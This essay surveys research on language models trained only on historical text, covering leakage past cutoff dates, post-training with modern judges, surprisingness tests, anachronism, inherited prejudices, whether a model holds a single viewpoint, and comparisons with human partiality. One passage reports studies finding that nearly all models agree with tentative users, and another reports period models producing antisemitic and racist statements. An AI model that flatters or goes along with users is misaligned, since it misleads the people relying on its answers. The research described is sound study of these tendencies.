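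A modern book can contain no obviously modern words, so Kocur also checked the sources of 3,978 documents and found 13 scans from collections that lend modern, copyrighted editions. Checking the recorded dates had not caught any of them. After training, Kocur read the records of the other main source, a library of transcribed literature, and found translations from after the cutoff year, including eleven volumes of Proust from the late 1930s. Text that is certainly from after the cutoff makes up 0.04 per cent of the corpus, and text from this library that might be makes up at most 0.38 per cent.

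Dating is least reliable for books with no publication date, as in the open collections of classical Chinese. *Lüshi-1840* first dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This method mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting corpus included modern material but hardly anything from the two centuries before 1840. Given a list of reign names up to the one current in 1840, the model's top prediction for the next character was the first character of the following reign's name, although that reign started in 1851. After the books were re-dated, that character fell to 203rd place.

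Even the repaired corpus contained text from after the cutoff year, including 2,741 notes by the 1924 editor of a medical classic. None of the tests on the finished model revealed this text. If a model knows very little about a period, a few documents from it barely affect the model's answers, so passing the tests can't prove that the corpus is free of later text.

### Post-training without modern answers

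A model trained only on text from before 1931 also needs examples of how to answer questions, but that text contains no chatbot conversations. If developers use ordinary post-training data, they teach the model modern facts and a modern idea of a good answer.

Levine and colleagues began with old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks, dictionaries and guides to letter-writing. They turned these into pairs of requests and answers and trained talkie on them. Talkie then answered a range of new requests while Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the results, and training made the kinds of answer Claude preferred more likely. The average rating Claude gave talkie for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, the researchers trained talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

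Training with a modern AI judge brings modern habits back even if no modern fact gets through. It makes the model more likely to write answers that the judge scores highly, and those scores reflect modern conventions of tone, length and layout. After this stage, an earlier version of talkie answered in lists of short numbered points, like an article on a website. Levine and colleagues say that an AI judge will inevitably have some influence of this kind, and they hope eventually to use period models as judges.

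Luo and colleagues instead restricted the words that TypewriterLM could learn to answer with. Each example answer comes from a passage written before 1914. Let V(p) be the set of words in passage p, and let A be a short list of function words such as *the*, *this* and *thou*. A program accepts an answer only if

every word of the answer belongs to V(p) or to A.

Any number in the answer must also appear in the passage. The program allows small repairs, such as a changed word ending or a word rejoined after a page break, but only if the result still comes from the passage. For example, if the passage explains how to keep eggs in lime water, an answer could tell the user to do that, but it could not recommend a refrigerator or call the method sustainable.

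Claude Opus wrote a question to fit each of the first 1,000 answers, and people checked the questions for modern knowledge. Luo and colleagues then trained a copy of TypewriterLM to produce a question from an answer, and used it to generate a larger set of 287,860 question-answer pairs. Every answer in this larger set still comes from a historical passage.

The method does not remove modern influence completely. Modern models ranked the first answers and filtered the larger set, so they could still favour passages that resemble a modern assistant's replies. The word rule also does not help if the source passage is misdated. The version trained on the larger set gave the correct founding year for the International Labour Organization, 1919, and Luo and colleagues have not found the source of this information.

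Restricting the answers seems to lower their quality only slightly. Luo and colleagues compared TypewriterLM with GPT-1900, another period model, which was trained on answers that modern models wrote without restrictions. On 376 requests suitable for a historical model, GPT-4o-mini preferred TypewriterLM's answer 46.5 per cent of the time after training on the small set and 42.0 per cent after training on the large one. Because GPT-4o-mini is itself a modern model, it may have favoured GPT-1900's answers because they sounded familiar.

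### Surprisingness at the cutoff

Researchers can also test a cutoff without asking the model any questions. They take short descriptions of dated events and measure how improbable the model finds each one. This is the model's surprisingness, measured in bits per byte. It uses the same loss as pretraining, added up over the description and divided by its length:

surprisingness = −ln(probability of the text) ÷ (ln 2 × number of bytes)

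Dividing by ln 2 converts natural logarithms into bits. A byte is one letter or space in plain English text. Researchers divide by the number of bytes because different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so averages per token would not be comparable across models.

Suppose a model splits a 50-byte event description into ten tokens and assigns each a probability of 1/64. Each token takes 6 bits to encode, so the description takes 60 bits, or 1.2 bits per byte. If the description of a later event has the same length and number of tokens, but each token gets a probability of 1/256, it takes 80 bits, or 1.6 bits per byte. The model assigns the second description about one-millionth the probability of the first, even though the two differ by only 0.4 bits per byte.

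These figures are close to real ones. Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. For each model, they calculated the average surprisingness of events before its cutoff and of events after it. The table gives results for the base model where the makers released one separately. Mr. Chatterbox is a small model trained on Victorian British texts.

| Model | Cutoff | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Ratio |
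|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.671 | 2.254 | 1.35 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |

For comparison, Luo and colleagues tested a modern model, Llama 3.1 8B. The surprisingness of events to this model stayed fairly flat from 1700 onward and fell slightly for recent decades, which its corpus covers best. It rose by a factor of 1.42 at the model's 2023 cutoff, though only 38 events came after that date. Levine and colleagues found a similar rise for talkie with nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature. Surprisingness rose after 1930, most sharply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

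New vocabulary is one of several possible causes of the rise. Later events involve new names and words, and a model may assign *television* a low probability even when the event itself is not hard to foresee. Kocur isolated the effect of vocabulary by putting period words and later words into matched sentences. The largest Polish model needed about 3.1 more bits per byte for words from after 1918 than for period words, a gap that two modern Polish models did not show.

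Surprisingness also starts to rise shortly before the cutoff in the English models. One explanation, from *Lüshi-1840*, is that authors take years to write about events. *Lüshi-1840* tested its model on Chinese court annals compiled after 1840 and divided the model's surprisingness by that of a modern model. This ratio was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820, compared with about 1.00 for other modern models. But it had already started to rise for events in the 1820s. The court chronicles in the corpus end in 1820, and officials did not compile those of the next reign until 1856. A model trained only on text written up to 1840 therefore has thin coverage of events after about 1820.

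The makers confirmed this by training smaller models on different corpora. Adding later court records and some other books from after 1840, which increased the text by only 2.7 per cent, lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16. The two models gave nearly the same results for every decade up to the 1810s and diverged from the 1820s onward, when the added records begin. This is good evidence that the measure responds to what is in the corpus.

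A jump in surprisingness is weak evidence of an exact cutoff. An earlier version of the Chinese model showed a jump at 1644, the year its corpus effectively ended, but the researchers had also switched test books at that year. Passages from the second book about years before 1644 already had high surprisingness, so the jump came from the change of book. Modern models present similar problems. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports that estimates from a closely related measure missed the cutoffs of 13 models by an average of 2.71 years. A method based on verb tense, which checks whether a model predicts *was* or *will be* for each year, missed by 0.85 years.

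Luo and colleagues ran a more direct test, asking each model to explain an event and give its year. They used 1,744 events that a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could identify correctly, and Gemini graded the answers. The strict standard required the right year and some correct detail beyond the question. The chat version of talkie met this standard for 34.5 per cent of events from before its cutoff and none from after it. The version of TypewriterLM trained on the larger question set met it for 6.2 per cent of events from before its cutoff and 0.1 per cent (one event) from after it.

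These low figures are weak evidence against leakage. TypewriterLM fails to recall most events that its corpus probably covers, so it would also fail to recall most leaked events. Under a looser standard that did not require the year, it recalled 20.3 per cent of earlier events and 0.6 per cent of later ones, or about one later event for every 34 earlier ones if both groups had the same number of questions. Some of the correct answers about later events may be lucky guesses. The strict test gave talkie a perfect score, which is compatible with its makers' report that it has picked up details of the United Nations, because the test covers only certain events and asks about each in only one way.

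### Whether a modern model can imitate the past

Training a period model from scratch is expensive, so a historian might prefer to tell a modern model to write as if it were 1913. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) compared this approach with further training a modern model on period text and with pretraining a model only on period text. For the pretraining approach, they built GPT-1914, a 774-million-parameter model trained on books from 1880 to 1914.

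In the first experiment, the models continued passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. GPT-4o was given the date and either one or twenty example passages. Another model, trained to estimate when a text was written, then dated the continuations. Underwood and colleagues compared the spread of these dates with the spread for real period text, using a measure that is zero when the two match exactly. GPT-1914 scored 0.006. GPT-4o scored 0.310 with one example and 0.350 with twenty, so extra examples did not help. Most of GPT-4o's continuations looked like twenty-first-century prose.

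Further training worked far better on this test. After training on about 2,000 period passages, the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.002, slightly closer to real period text than GPT-1914 was. But the judge could detect little more than style, which is easier to imitate than the limits of what people knew at the time.

For a harder test, Underwood and colleagues selected 250 passages on subjects that people understood differently a century ago. One was an encyclopedia entry on Alsace, which then belonged to Germany. Another described beriberi, now known to be a vitamin deficiency, as a fungal disease. In a third, the writer imagined brilliant colours at sunrise on the moon, because nobody had yet seen photographs of an airless world. The researchers wrote a question for each passage, trained GPT-4o-mini on most of the question-passage pairs, and tested it on the rest.

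Experts then saw four answers to the same question and tried to pick the one from a real period source. Experts who could not tell the answers apart would pick each source a quarter of the time.

| Source of the answer | Chosen as authentic |
|---|---|
| Real text from 1905–1914 | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini after training on period text | 30% |
| GPT-4o with instructions only | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini with instructions only | 4% |

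Models that were only instructed to imitate the period did badly. As many as a fifth of their answers included remarks that revealed knowledge of what came later, such as that something was not yet known in 1914. Further training made the imitation much more convincing, but the experts still preferred the real text by a wide margin.

Underwood and colleagues tentatively conclude that reliable simulation of the past may require pretraining on period text. Their results support this only in part. They show that instructions and light training leave detectable anachronism, but the experts' test did not include GPT-1914, whose prose was less coherent than the larger models'. The modern models were also from 2024, and current ones may imitate the past better. But even a modern model that showed no sign of its knowledge of 1914 would still have that knowledge, and it could affect which dangers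 the model mentions. Göttlich and colleagues likewise argue that no prompt can fully remove such hindsight.

Pretraining on old text creates a problem that more computing won't solve. Underwood and colleagues point out that no authentic conversations exist between a twenty-first-century questioner and a respondent from 1914. Anyone who wants to talk to a period model therefore has to rely on modern inventions of such conversations.

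### The moral and political views of period models

Period models repeat prejudices that were common in print. Kocur warns that the Polish models produce antisemitic statements. *Lüshi-1840* has a similar warning about views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy. Jacob Polay, Chloë Farr and Jessica Jack analysed talkie and found serious methodological and historical distortions, according to Múlt-kor's *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026). The Hungarian headline calls the model exclusionary, racist and sexist.

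Talkie's makers caution that the model reflects the culture and values of its texts and can offend users. Luo and colleagues say that TypewriterLM reflects "one possible 1913 worldview", and promise warnings and guardrails with future releases. The Ranke-4B team plans to control who can use sensitive material through what daily.dev calls a responsible access framework. Guardrails are reasonable for a public chatbot, but historians studying old prejudices need a version without them.

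Underwood and colleagues note that early twentieth-century writers often made racial generalisations when describing places outside Europe. A model trained on their books will tend to do the same, and it has much less text by the people they described. Göttlich and colleagues report the scholar Ahmad's argument that period models can reproduce colonial hierarchies because archives preserved, and libraries digitised, far more writing from some societies than from others. An offensive answer from such a model is therefore better evidence of what publishers printed than of what most people believed.

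A mild answer is also hard to interpret, because it might come from a humane strand in the old text, from leaked documents, or from a modern judge in post-training. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that modern social values could have leaked into TypewriterLM without their event test detecting it, because values aren't tied to specific dates. Human readers also find answers hard to judge. When Underwood and colleagues asked three experts whether answers were plausible for 1914, the experts agreed 79.4 per cent of the time, but only moderately after correcting for chance. The researchers describe one difficulty as deciding "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?"

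## Whether a model holds a single point of view

When asked who is president of the United States, talkie-1930 may answer Herbert Hoover, who held the office in 1930. In another conversation it may name "Mr. Buchanan" and say that his expected successor is "Mr. Lincoln", which would date the answer to the winter of 1860–61. The historian Benjamin Breen reports both answers, from testing the model before its release, in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* A worldview normally belongs to one person, who could not have given both answers on the same day.

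People describe a model's viewpoint in three main ways. On the single-speaker account, a model has opinions much as a person does, and its answers express them. On the crowd account, a model can produce the answers of many speakers, and each prompt selects one. On the no-viewpoint account, a model has no opinions, only answers that vary with the wording of the question.

These accounts predict different answers when a user asks talkie what year it is and then, in the same conversation, who is on the British throne. If the model speaks as a single person, it would give the same year and monarch every time. If it speaks as a different person in each conversation, it might answer 1860 and Victoria in one and 1925 and George V in the next, but the monarch would always match the year. If it has no viewpoint, mismatched answers would be common, and rewording either question could change the answer.

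### A crowd of possible speakers

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds give the best-known version of the crowd account in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They point out that if a base model's prompt describes a helpful assistant, the most likely continuation is what such an assistant would write, so the model is in effect playing a role. Unlike an actor who studies one part in advance, the model keeps many parts open and narrows them down as the conversation proceeds. They call these parts simulacra and say that they exist in superposition, meaning that the model has a probability distribution over all the characters that fit the text so far.

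Shanahan and colleagues argue that a model never settles on one character, and that there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice of the base LLM". They illustrate this with a guessing game in which a user tells a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, and finally asks what the object was. If the user then regenerates that last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits its earlier answers equally well. This could not happen if it had settled on an object at the start. They concede that a chatbot could record the object in a hidden monologue. Many current assistants do write hidden reasoning before they reply, so the demonstration is less convincing for them than for base models, which were the paper's main subject.

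Unusually, the crowd account explains limited perspective as role-play. A model whose training text ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may state confidently that France are the champions. Shanahan and colleagues describe such a model as playing a well-informed person in 2018. If they are right, a period model could answer as if from any date that its corpus and the user's wording make likely, not necessarily its cutoff year.

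Breen's informal test of talkie fits this. Breen asked 100 instances what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860, about seventy years before the cutoff. Breen also asked 70 instances for their profession, age and place of residence. The answers overwhelmingly described men, and surprisingly often gave London as the residence. Professions included physician, journalist, gentleman and compositor (typesetter). This is roughly the sort of man who published in English in the nineteenth century.

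A hundred runs are enough to show that talkie does not reliably place itself in 1930, because a median of 1860 would be extremely unlikely if even two thirds of its answers gave a year close to 1930. Seventy runs are enough to detect a large male majority among the speakers, since the margin of error on a share of 80 per cent is about nine points either way, but too few to find rare speakers reliably. If one answer in a hundred came from a female mill worker, for example, about half of all tests with seventy runs would contain no answer from her.

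More runs would not solve two other problems with the test. Breen reports one wording of the question about the year, and a different wording might produce another median. The test also used the chat version of talkie, so it measures the effects of pretraining and post-training together. Breen suspects that the etiquette manuals in the post-training data, including one from 1859, shifted the model back toward the Victorian era, although the base model contains plenty of information about the 1920s. Putting the same questions to the base model, in several wordings, would help separate the two effects.

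Breen also found that the wording of a request affected which period talkie's poems seemed to come from. A modern-sounding request produced a poem closer in style to the 1920s, while a request written in an eighteenth-century style produced more traditional rhyme. The crowd account predicts this, though Breen dated the poems by personal impression.

### One speaker after post-training

Describing a language model as a crowd of speakers may work well for a base model but poorly for an assistant. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, a user who asks a chatbot for its opinion mostly gets the Assistant's opinion. Some of their evidence comes from patterns of activity inside models that represent sarcasm or flattery in human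 characters. When researchers strengthen these patterns, the Assistant also becomes sarcastic or flattering, so a model seems to represent the Assistant as one more character. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, are unsure how complete this account is.

The best quantitative evidence that a model holds a single point of view concerns its beliefs about facts. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) reasoned that if a model has one degree of belief about whether a patient has kidney disease, for example, that number should predict its answers to many different questions about the patient. They wrote 16 prompts for each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney screening, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient if a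 missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm. From some of a model's answers they inferred a number z between 0 and 1 and used it to predict the rest.

For decisions where the prompt implied a threshold τ, they used this formula, in which α and β are constants estimated from the answers:

log-odds of yes = α + β × (log-odds of z − log-odds of τ)

Suppose z is 0.6, the threshold is one third and α is zero. The odds of disease are 1.5, three times the threshold odds of 0.5. If β is 3, the odds of a yes answer are 3 cubed, or 27 to 1. If β is 0.5, they are only about 1.7 to 1, so the decision depends only weakly on the belief. Smolin and Wilder found that stronger models' decisions came closer to following a sharp threshold.

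For the most capable models, a single hidden number per case put pairs of answers in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, but it did much worse for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions, so a single belief was a good summary. But some of this coherence may reflect competence, because answers that are all close to the truth are also close to one another. Questions of value have no such common target, so a model could estimate the risk of kidney disease consistently and still have no settled position on capital punishment.

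Even if some speaker holds these beliefs, it may not be the model. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that the philosopher David Chalmers rejects the model as the holder, partly because a model stays the same during a conversation while whatever is talking changes. He prefers the thread, meaning the continuing conversation, even if the software switches models partway through. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends realism about characters, the view that the character in a conversation is real and that people can sensibly treat it as having beliefs. Shanahan has also softened his position a little, writing in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) that the word "belief" needs less caution as systems gain abilities such as sight and web search. If each conversation has its own speaker, testers have to sample many conversations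 to learn about the model.

### Answers that depend on the question

The best support for the no-viewpoint account comes from *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). The researchers gave five leading models 180 questions from international surveys and changed only the presentation, either by reversing the order of the options or by asking for a number instead of words. These changes often moved the answers by more than the typical spread between countries. The researchers also told the models to answer as people from each of 15 countries would. Even with automatically tuned prompts, the models' answers were on average almost twice as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from one another. This is a problem for the crowd account too, because a prompt that names a nationality ought to produce a speaker with that nationality's opinions.

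Khan and colleagues also re-examined a finding that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. The original study had forced the model to choose. When Khan and colleagues offered "no preference" as an option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries, and when they removed it, the model's choices again produced an uneven ranking. They conclude that the ranking came from the format of the question. But a speaker who valued all lives equally would also choose "no preference" every time, so the experiment discredits the reported ranking without showing that GPT-4o has no stable opinion.

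Small changes in a user's tone can also affect whether a model agrees. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 45 models and found that two single-token tags, added to an otherwise identical sentence, produced agreement rates 25 percentage points apart. Newer models often resisted a user who sounded confident, but nearly all of them went along with a tentative one. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) cites Lederman and Mahowald's description of language models as compressed libraries. These results fit that description, since a library contains thousands of opinions without holding any of them.

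The findings of Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, don't fit neatly into any of the three accounts. They gave language models survey questionnaires to test two rival ideas, that models can stand in for human respondents and that models represent particular social groups. On each topic, the models' answers were strongly biased and varied little, but the direction of the bias varied randomly from one topic to the next. The preprint of *Machine Bias* describes the answers to each question as covering only a small region of social space, and a different region each time. The answers to one question might resemble those of elderly churchgoers, and the answers to the next those of young city-dwellers, so as a set they match no group.

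Motoki et al. (2025) also found that the degree and direction of ChatGPT's political skew depend on the theme. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites evidence of low variance and a topic-dependent bias in models' answers to the World Values Survey. Reporting only an overall score can therefore be misleading, because a model that takes an extreme left-wing position on half the questions and an extreme right-wing one on the other half will have a moderate average.

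Low variance is evidence against the idea that an assistant draws its speakers from the corpus in proportion, because its answers would then differ from run to run about as much as the writers did. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* reports that models from many companies said oak 94 per cent of the time when asked to name a tree. The random direction of the bias is evidence against a speaker from any recognisable social group. But "machine bias" is compatible with a single steady speaker whose combination of opinions nobody shares. Researchers have to ask the same questions in different words to tell such a speaker from no speaker at all.

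### Whether stances survive rewording

Several studies have tested whether models keep the same stance when a question is reworded, and the larger commercial assistants are fairly consistent. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 issues, including the Kuril Islands and the blockade of Qatar, with three paraphrases of each question. Paraphrasing reversed the stance of GPT-5 and GPT-4o on only one issue each, but reversed that of the much smaller Mistral-7B on 11. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) similarly found that small models sometimes changed their vote on a motion when the wording changed, while larger ones rarely did.

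Alali and colleagues then tried to shift the models by adding arguments, reversing the question or translating it. The stance never changed in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. Some of the changes are consistent with having an opinion. GPT-5 said that demands for democracy drove the Arab Spring, then reversed itself after reading a short counterargument, as a person might. Reversals after translation are harder to explain this way, because translation adds no new argument. On disputes between countries with different languages, stances reversed between the two languages in 36.7 per cent of cases. GPT-4o-mini, for example, sided with Greece over the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and with Turkey when asked in Turkish.

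Studies using political questionnaires also find that models' answers change with the language of the questions, though by varying amounts. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), answers to original and paraphrased questions had correlations of 0.79 to 0.97, but answers still differed between English, Spanish and French. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) assigned political personas to models in 14 languages. Changing the language shifted each persona's position but usually left the personas in the same order, which suggests that a model doesn't represent political positions entirely separately in each language.

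Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, measured steadiness in eight more recent assistants. When they reworded all 18 items of a questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, the models' average scores hardly changed (a correlation of 0.99). On a broader survey of 42 questions, two runs of the same model gave different answers 13 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for runs of two different models. On a question with two options, a model that gave its usual answer about 93 per cent of the time would have a 13 per cent rate of disagreement between runs. Claude Opus 5's answers differed between runs 5 per cent of the time and DeepSeek V4 Flash's 21 per cent, almost as often as the answers of different models did on average. All eight models agreed on 53 of the survey's 119 positions, so much of any one model's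 apparent worldview is common to the others.

These worldviews were stable only when the context included no assigned role or earlier conversation. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues told the models they were tax accountants who help clients evade taxes, many answers on the broader survey changed, especially on moral and social questions. A 60-message conversation between two copies of a model moved later answers toward moral relativism. So if a model has a single point of view, it is a default that context can replace.

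Whether size or post-training produces this steadiness is less clear. For *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries and asked models about each post in five multiple-choice wordings. The table shows how often each model's answers agreed across wordings, for base models and the assistants built from them, first counting all answers and then excluding "neutral" and "not sure".

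| Model | Base, all answers | Assistant, all answers | Base, clear stances | Assistant, clear stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9% | 61.7% | 70.1% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.8% | 49.5% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 56.5% | 54.2% | 63.0% | 70.3% |

Post-training made two of the three models less consistent when every answer is counted, mainly, it seems, because assistants say "neutral" far more often than base models (22.1 per cent of the time for Gemma, up from 3.1), but not in every wording. When only clear stances are counted, post-training made Llama and Qwen slightly more consistent and barely improved Gemma's consistency. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent either, since Gemma was most consistent at 4 billion parameters and Qwen at 7 billion.

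Osman and colleagues compared sizes only up to 14 billion parameters, and politicians' posts are often hard to interpret out of context, so their results don't contradict the findings for GPT-5 or Claude Opus 5. But they show that a model that consistently picks the same multiple-choice option may not take the same stance in conversation. When Gemma's multiple-choice answers to a post mostly agreed with each other, its free reply to the same post took the same stance only 59.8 per cent of the time. Outsiders can't separate the effect of size from that of post-training in the large commercial assistants, because the companies seldom release the base models.

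### What a narrower corpus would change

"The model's perspective" reasonably describes a large assistant's default stance, in one language, on a topic where rewording the question doesn't change the answer. The phrase is less precise for a base model, which can write as many different speakers depending on the prompt. It doesn't refer to anything when the stance changes with the order of the answer options.

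Narrowing a corpus gives a model a more unified view only where it removes disagreements between the writers. A model trained on Jane Austen imitates one author. A corpus that ends in 1913 leaves out later writers but keeps both suffragists and their opponents, and talkie's corpus allowed it to answer from the standpoint of 1860 or 1930. If 70 per cent of the relevant passages take one side, two drawn at random will disagree 42 per cent of the time, however few places or years the passages come from. If the narrowing raises that share to 95 per cent, as using only one party's newspapers might, the rate of disagreement falls to about 10 per cent.

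Narrowing a corpus can also make a model's point of view less unified. Narrow corpora are usually small and tend to produce weaker models, which Smolin and Wilder found to be less coherent. Post-training may well do more to unify a model's answers than narrowing its corpus does. Claude Opus 5 learned from a very wide range of writers and rarely contradicts itself on a worldview survey, while talkie learned from a far narrower range and gives inconsistent answers about what year it is. However, the two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive. Breen suggests training models on the text of a single decade. Comparing one of these with a model of the same size, trained on the same amount of text from a whole century, would test the effect of narrowing directly.

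## How a model's partiality compares with a person's

People sometimes defend a slanted model by pointing out that people are slanted too. A farmer who has never left one valley and a historian who reads only French both see just part of the world, and nobody thinks their judgement worthless for that reason. This argument from human partiality has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every person judges from limited experience.
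2. Other people make allowances for this and do not dismiss the person.
3. A model trained on a narrow corpus is in the same position.
4. Therefore people should make the same allowances for the model.

The word *partial* means both incomplete and favouring one side, and this ambiguity can make a weakness in the argument hard to see. People forgive an incomplete view more readily than favouritism, and a model may show either.

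### Limited experience in people

Few people dispute that people judge from limited experience, but philosophers disagree about what follows. In *Truth and Method* (1960), the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer argued that people need a limited starting point to understand anything. Readers bring expectations from their upbringing and tradition to a text, and could not make sense of it without them. Gadamer called these expectations prejudices, meaning judgements made before examination, whether right or wrong. He called everything a person can see from a given position a horizon. Horizons can change, and a reader of an old book may end up with a view that neither reader nor author had at the start, but only if the reader takes the book seriously and revises mistaken expectations in light of it. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that a tradition may serve the powerful, and that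 people who grew up in it may fail to notice this even when they read with an open mind.

Haraway (1988), in *Situated Knowledges*, defends partial perspective as a feminist critic of science. People often present scientific knowledge as if nobody had produced it, which Haraway calls "the god trick of seeing everything from nowhere". She would rather people stated where they see from. Insects' eyes, human eyes and spy satellites all pick out different things, and someone who knows which of them produced a picture can allow for its limits. Haraway also rejects the relativist claim that all views are equally good. She thinks relativists perform the same trick, because they claim to be "everywhere equally" and so never answer for a view of their own. Neuman's suggestion that a language model might offer a view from everywhere is open to this objection.

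Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, argues that some positions are better than others as places to start an inquiry. Standpoint theory, which Harding defends, holds that in a society divided by class, race or sex, the activities of people at the top limit what they can understand about it. In an example from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, women do the cleaning and nursing, and men who are free to do abstract work all day may see those tasks as part of nature and overlook the labour involved. A researcher who starts from the women's lives will ask who does this work and why, and the answers also explain a good deal about the men. Anyone can ask such questions, and Harding adds that a good starting point doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

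Harding also explains why careful methods may leave a bias in place. Scientists who check one another's results can catch an individual's assumptions but tend to miss those the whole community shares. A corpus of library books has the same weakness, since comparing a million authors won't reveal what all of them took for granted. If Harding is right, a model trained almost entirely on books, like TypewriterLM, has a poor basis for identifying what published authors overlooked.

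### When people make allowances

How much allowance people make for someone's limited view depends on what is limiting it. Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* distinguishes the two phenomena in its title, which people often confuse. An epistemic bubble leaves out relevant sources, perhaps by accident. Nguyen imagines someone whose friends are all reliable professors of aesthetics. They report every development in opera and ballet, but nobody mentions that the country is sliding into fascism. The fault lies in the network rather than in any one friend, and hearing the missing news is enough to burst the bubble.

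Members of an echo chamber have learned to distrust outsiders, so hearing news they had missed may leave their beliefs unchanged or even strengthen them. Nguyen's example is an online forum whose members believed that a pizza restaurant housed a child-trafficking ring. One member entered the restaurant with a rifle, found no captive children and surrendered. The other members decided that he was a paid actor.

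A model with a perspective limitation is usually more like a person in a bubble than one in an echo chamber, because a user can often supply the missing fact. But a narrow corpus could also reproduce an echo chamber. If a party's newspapers quote the rival press only to call it dishonest, a model trained on them will learn that an attack usually follows such a quotation. Given an article from the rival press, the model may attack it instead of using the information in it.

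Nguyen argues that people who grew up in an echo chamber may reason well and still go wrong, so they may not be fully responsible for their beliefs. This is a good reason not to blame them, but it doesn't justify accepting their beliefs. *The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble* (2022), a reply to philosophers who defend some bubbles, argues that bubbles and echo chambers are always bad for knowledge and that people in one should try to get out.

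People are much less forgiving of favouritism than of a limited perspective, because more information may not correct it. In *They Saw a Game* (1954), the psychologists Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril showed students from Dartmouth and Princeton the same film of a rough football match between their colleges. The Princeton students counted an average of 9.8 infractions by the Dartmouth team, and the Dartmouth students counted 4.3. Courts recognise this problem when they keep a defendant's mother off the jury, even though they let her testify.

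People can favour their own group even when the basis for it is trivial. *Truth or Tribe* (2026), a study of AI agents, cites the psychologist Henri Tajfel's 1970 experiments. Tajfel told schoolboys that they belonged to a group that preferred the painter Klee or to one that preferred Kandinsky, then asked them to divide money between other boys. They favoured their own group, although they gained nothing personally and didn't know who else was in it.

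### Attachment and interest

A model has no children, wages or home town, but it may learn favouritism from text written by people who have them. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) tested whether models reproduce the human habit of praising "us" and disparaging "them". They had 77 models each write 2,000 sentences beginning "We are" or "They are", and used another program to classify the sentences as positive, neutral or negative.

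When 56 language models continued sentences from only the opening words "We are" or "They are", the odds of a positive sentence were 93 per cent higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 115 per cent higher after "They are". In sentences written by people, taken from four web corpora, the corresponding figures were 68 and 70 per cent. Most of the models did not differ significantly from the human average, and post-trained models tended to show smaller gaps between "We are" and "They are" sentences.

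Hu and colleagues then trained several older models further on posts by US Republicans and Democrats on Twitter. The gap in positive sentences rose from 86 to 361 per cent, and the gap in negative sentences from 83 to 550 per cent. They also trained one small model on the posts after removing all the positive sentences about "us" and negative sentences about "them". Its gaps stayed near their original level or fell below it, which is good evidence that the partisan text caused the increase.

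It is less certain what the test measures. Companies often introduce themselves online with "We are", and one model's sentence in the study describes "a group of talented young people", so the difference between "we" and "they" may partly reflect marketing. A model trained on Republican posts wrote of "the evil Democrats who have failed America", but it was continuing text as Republican posters might, without belonging to their party. Readers may still find this copied favouritism as persuasive as a person's.

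People can also be more hostile than the models they talk to. In the 2023 preprint, Hu and colleagues examined two large collections of real chatbot conversations. In users' own messages, the odds of a negative sentence were 120 to 208 per cent higher after "They are" than after "We are", compared with 40 to 78 per cent in the models' replies. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2025) found similar gaps in Chinese text from ten models and across 240 social groups. The 2026 version adds that post-training often narrowed the gap in positive and negative wording but had less effect on the gap in toxic language.

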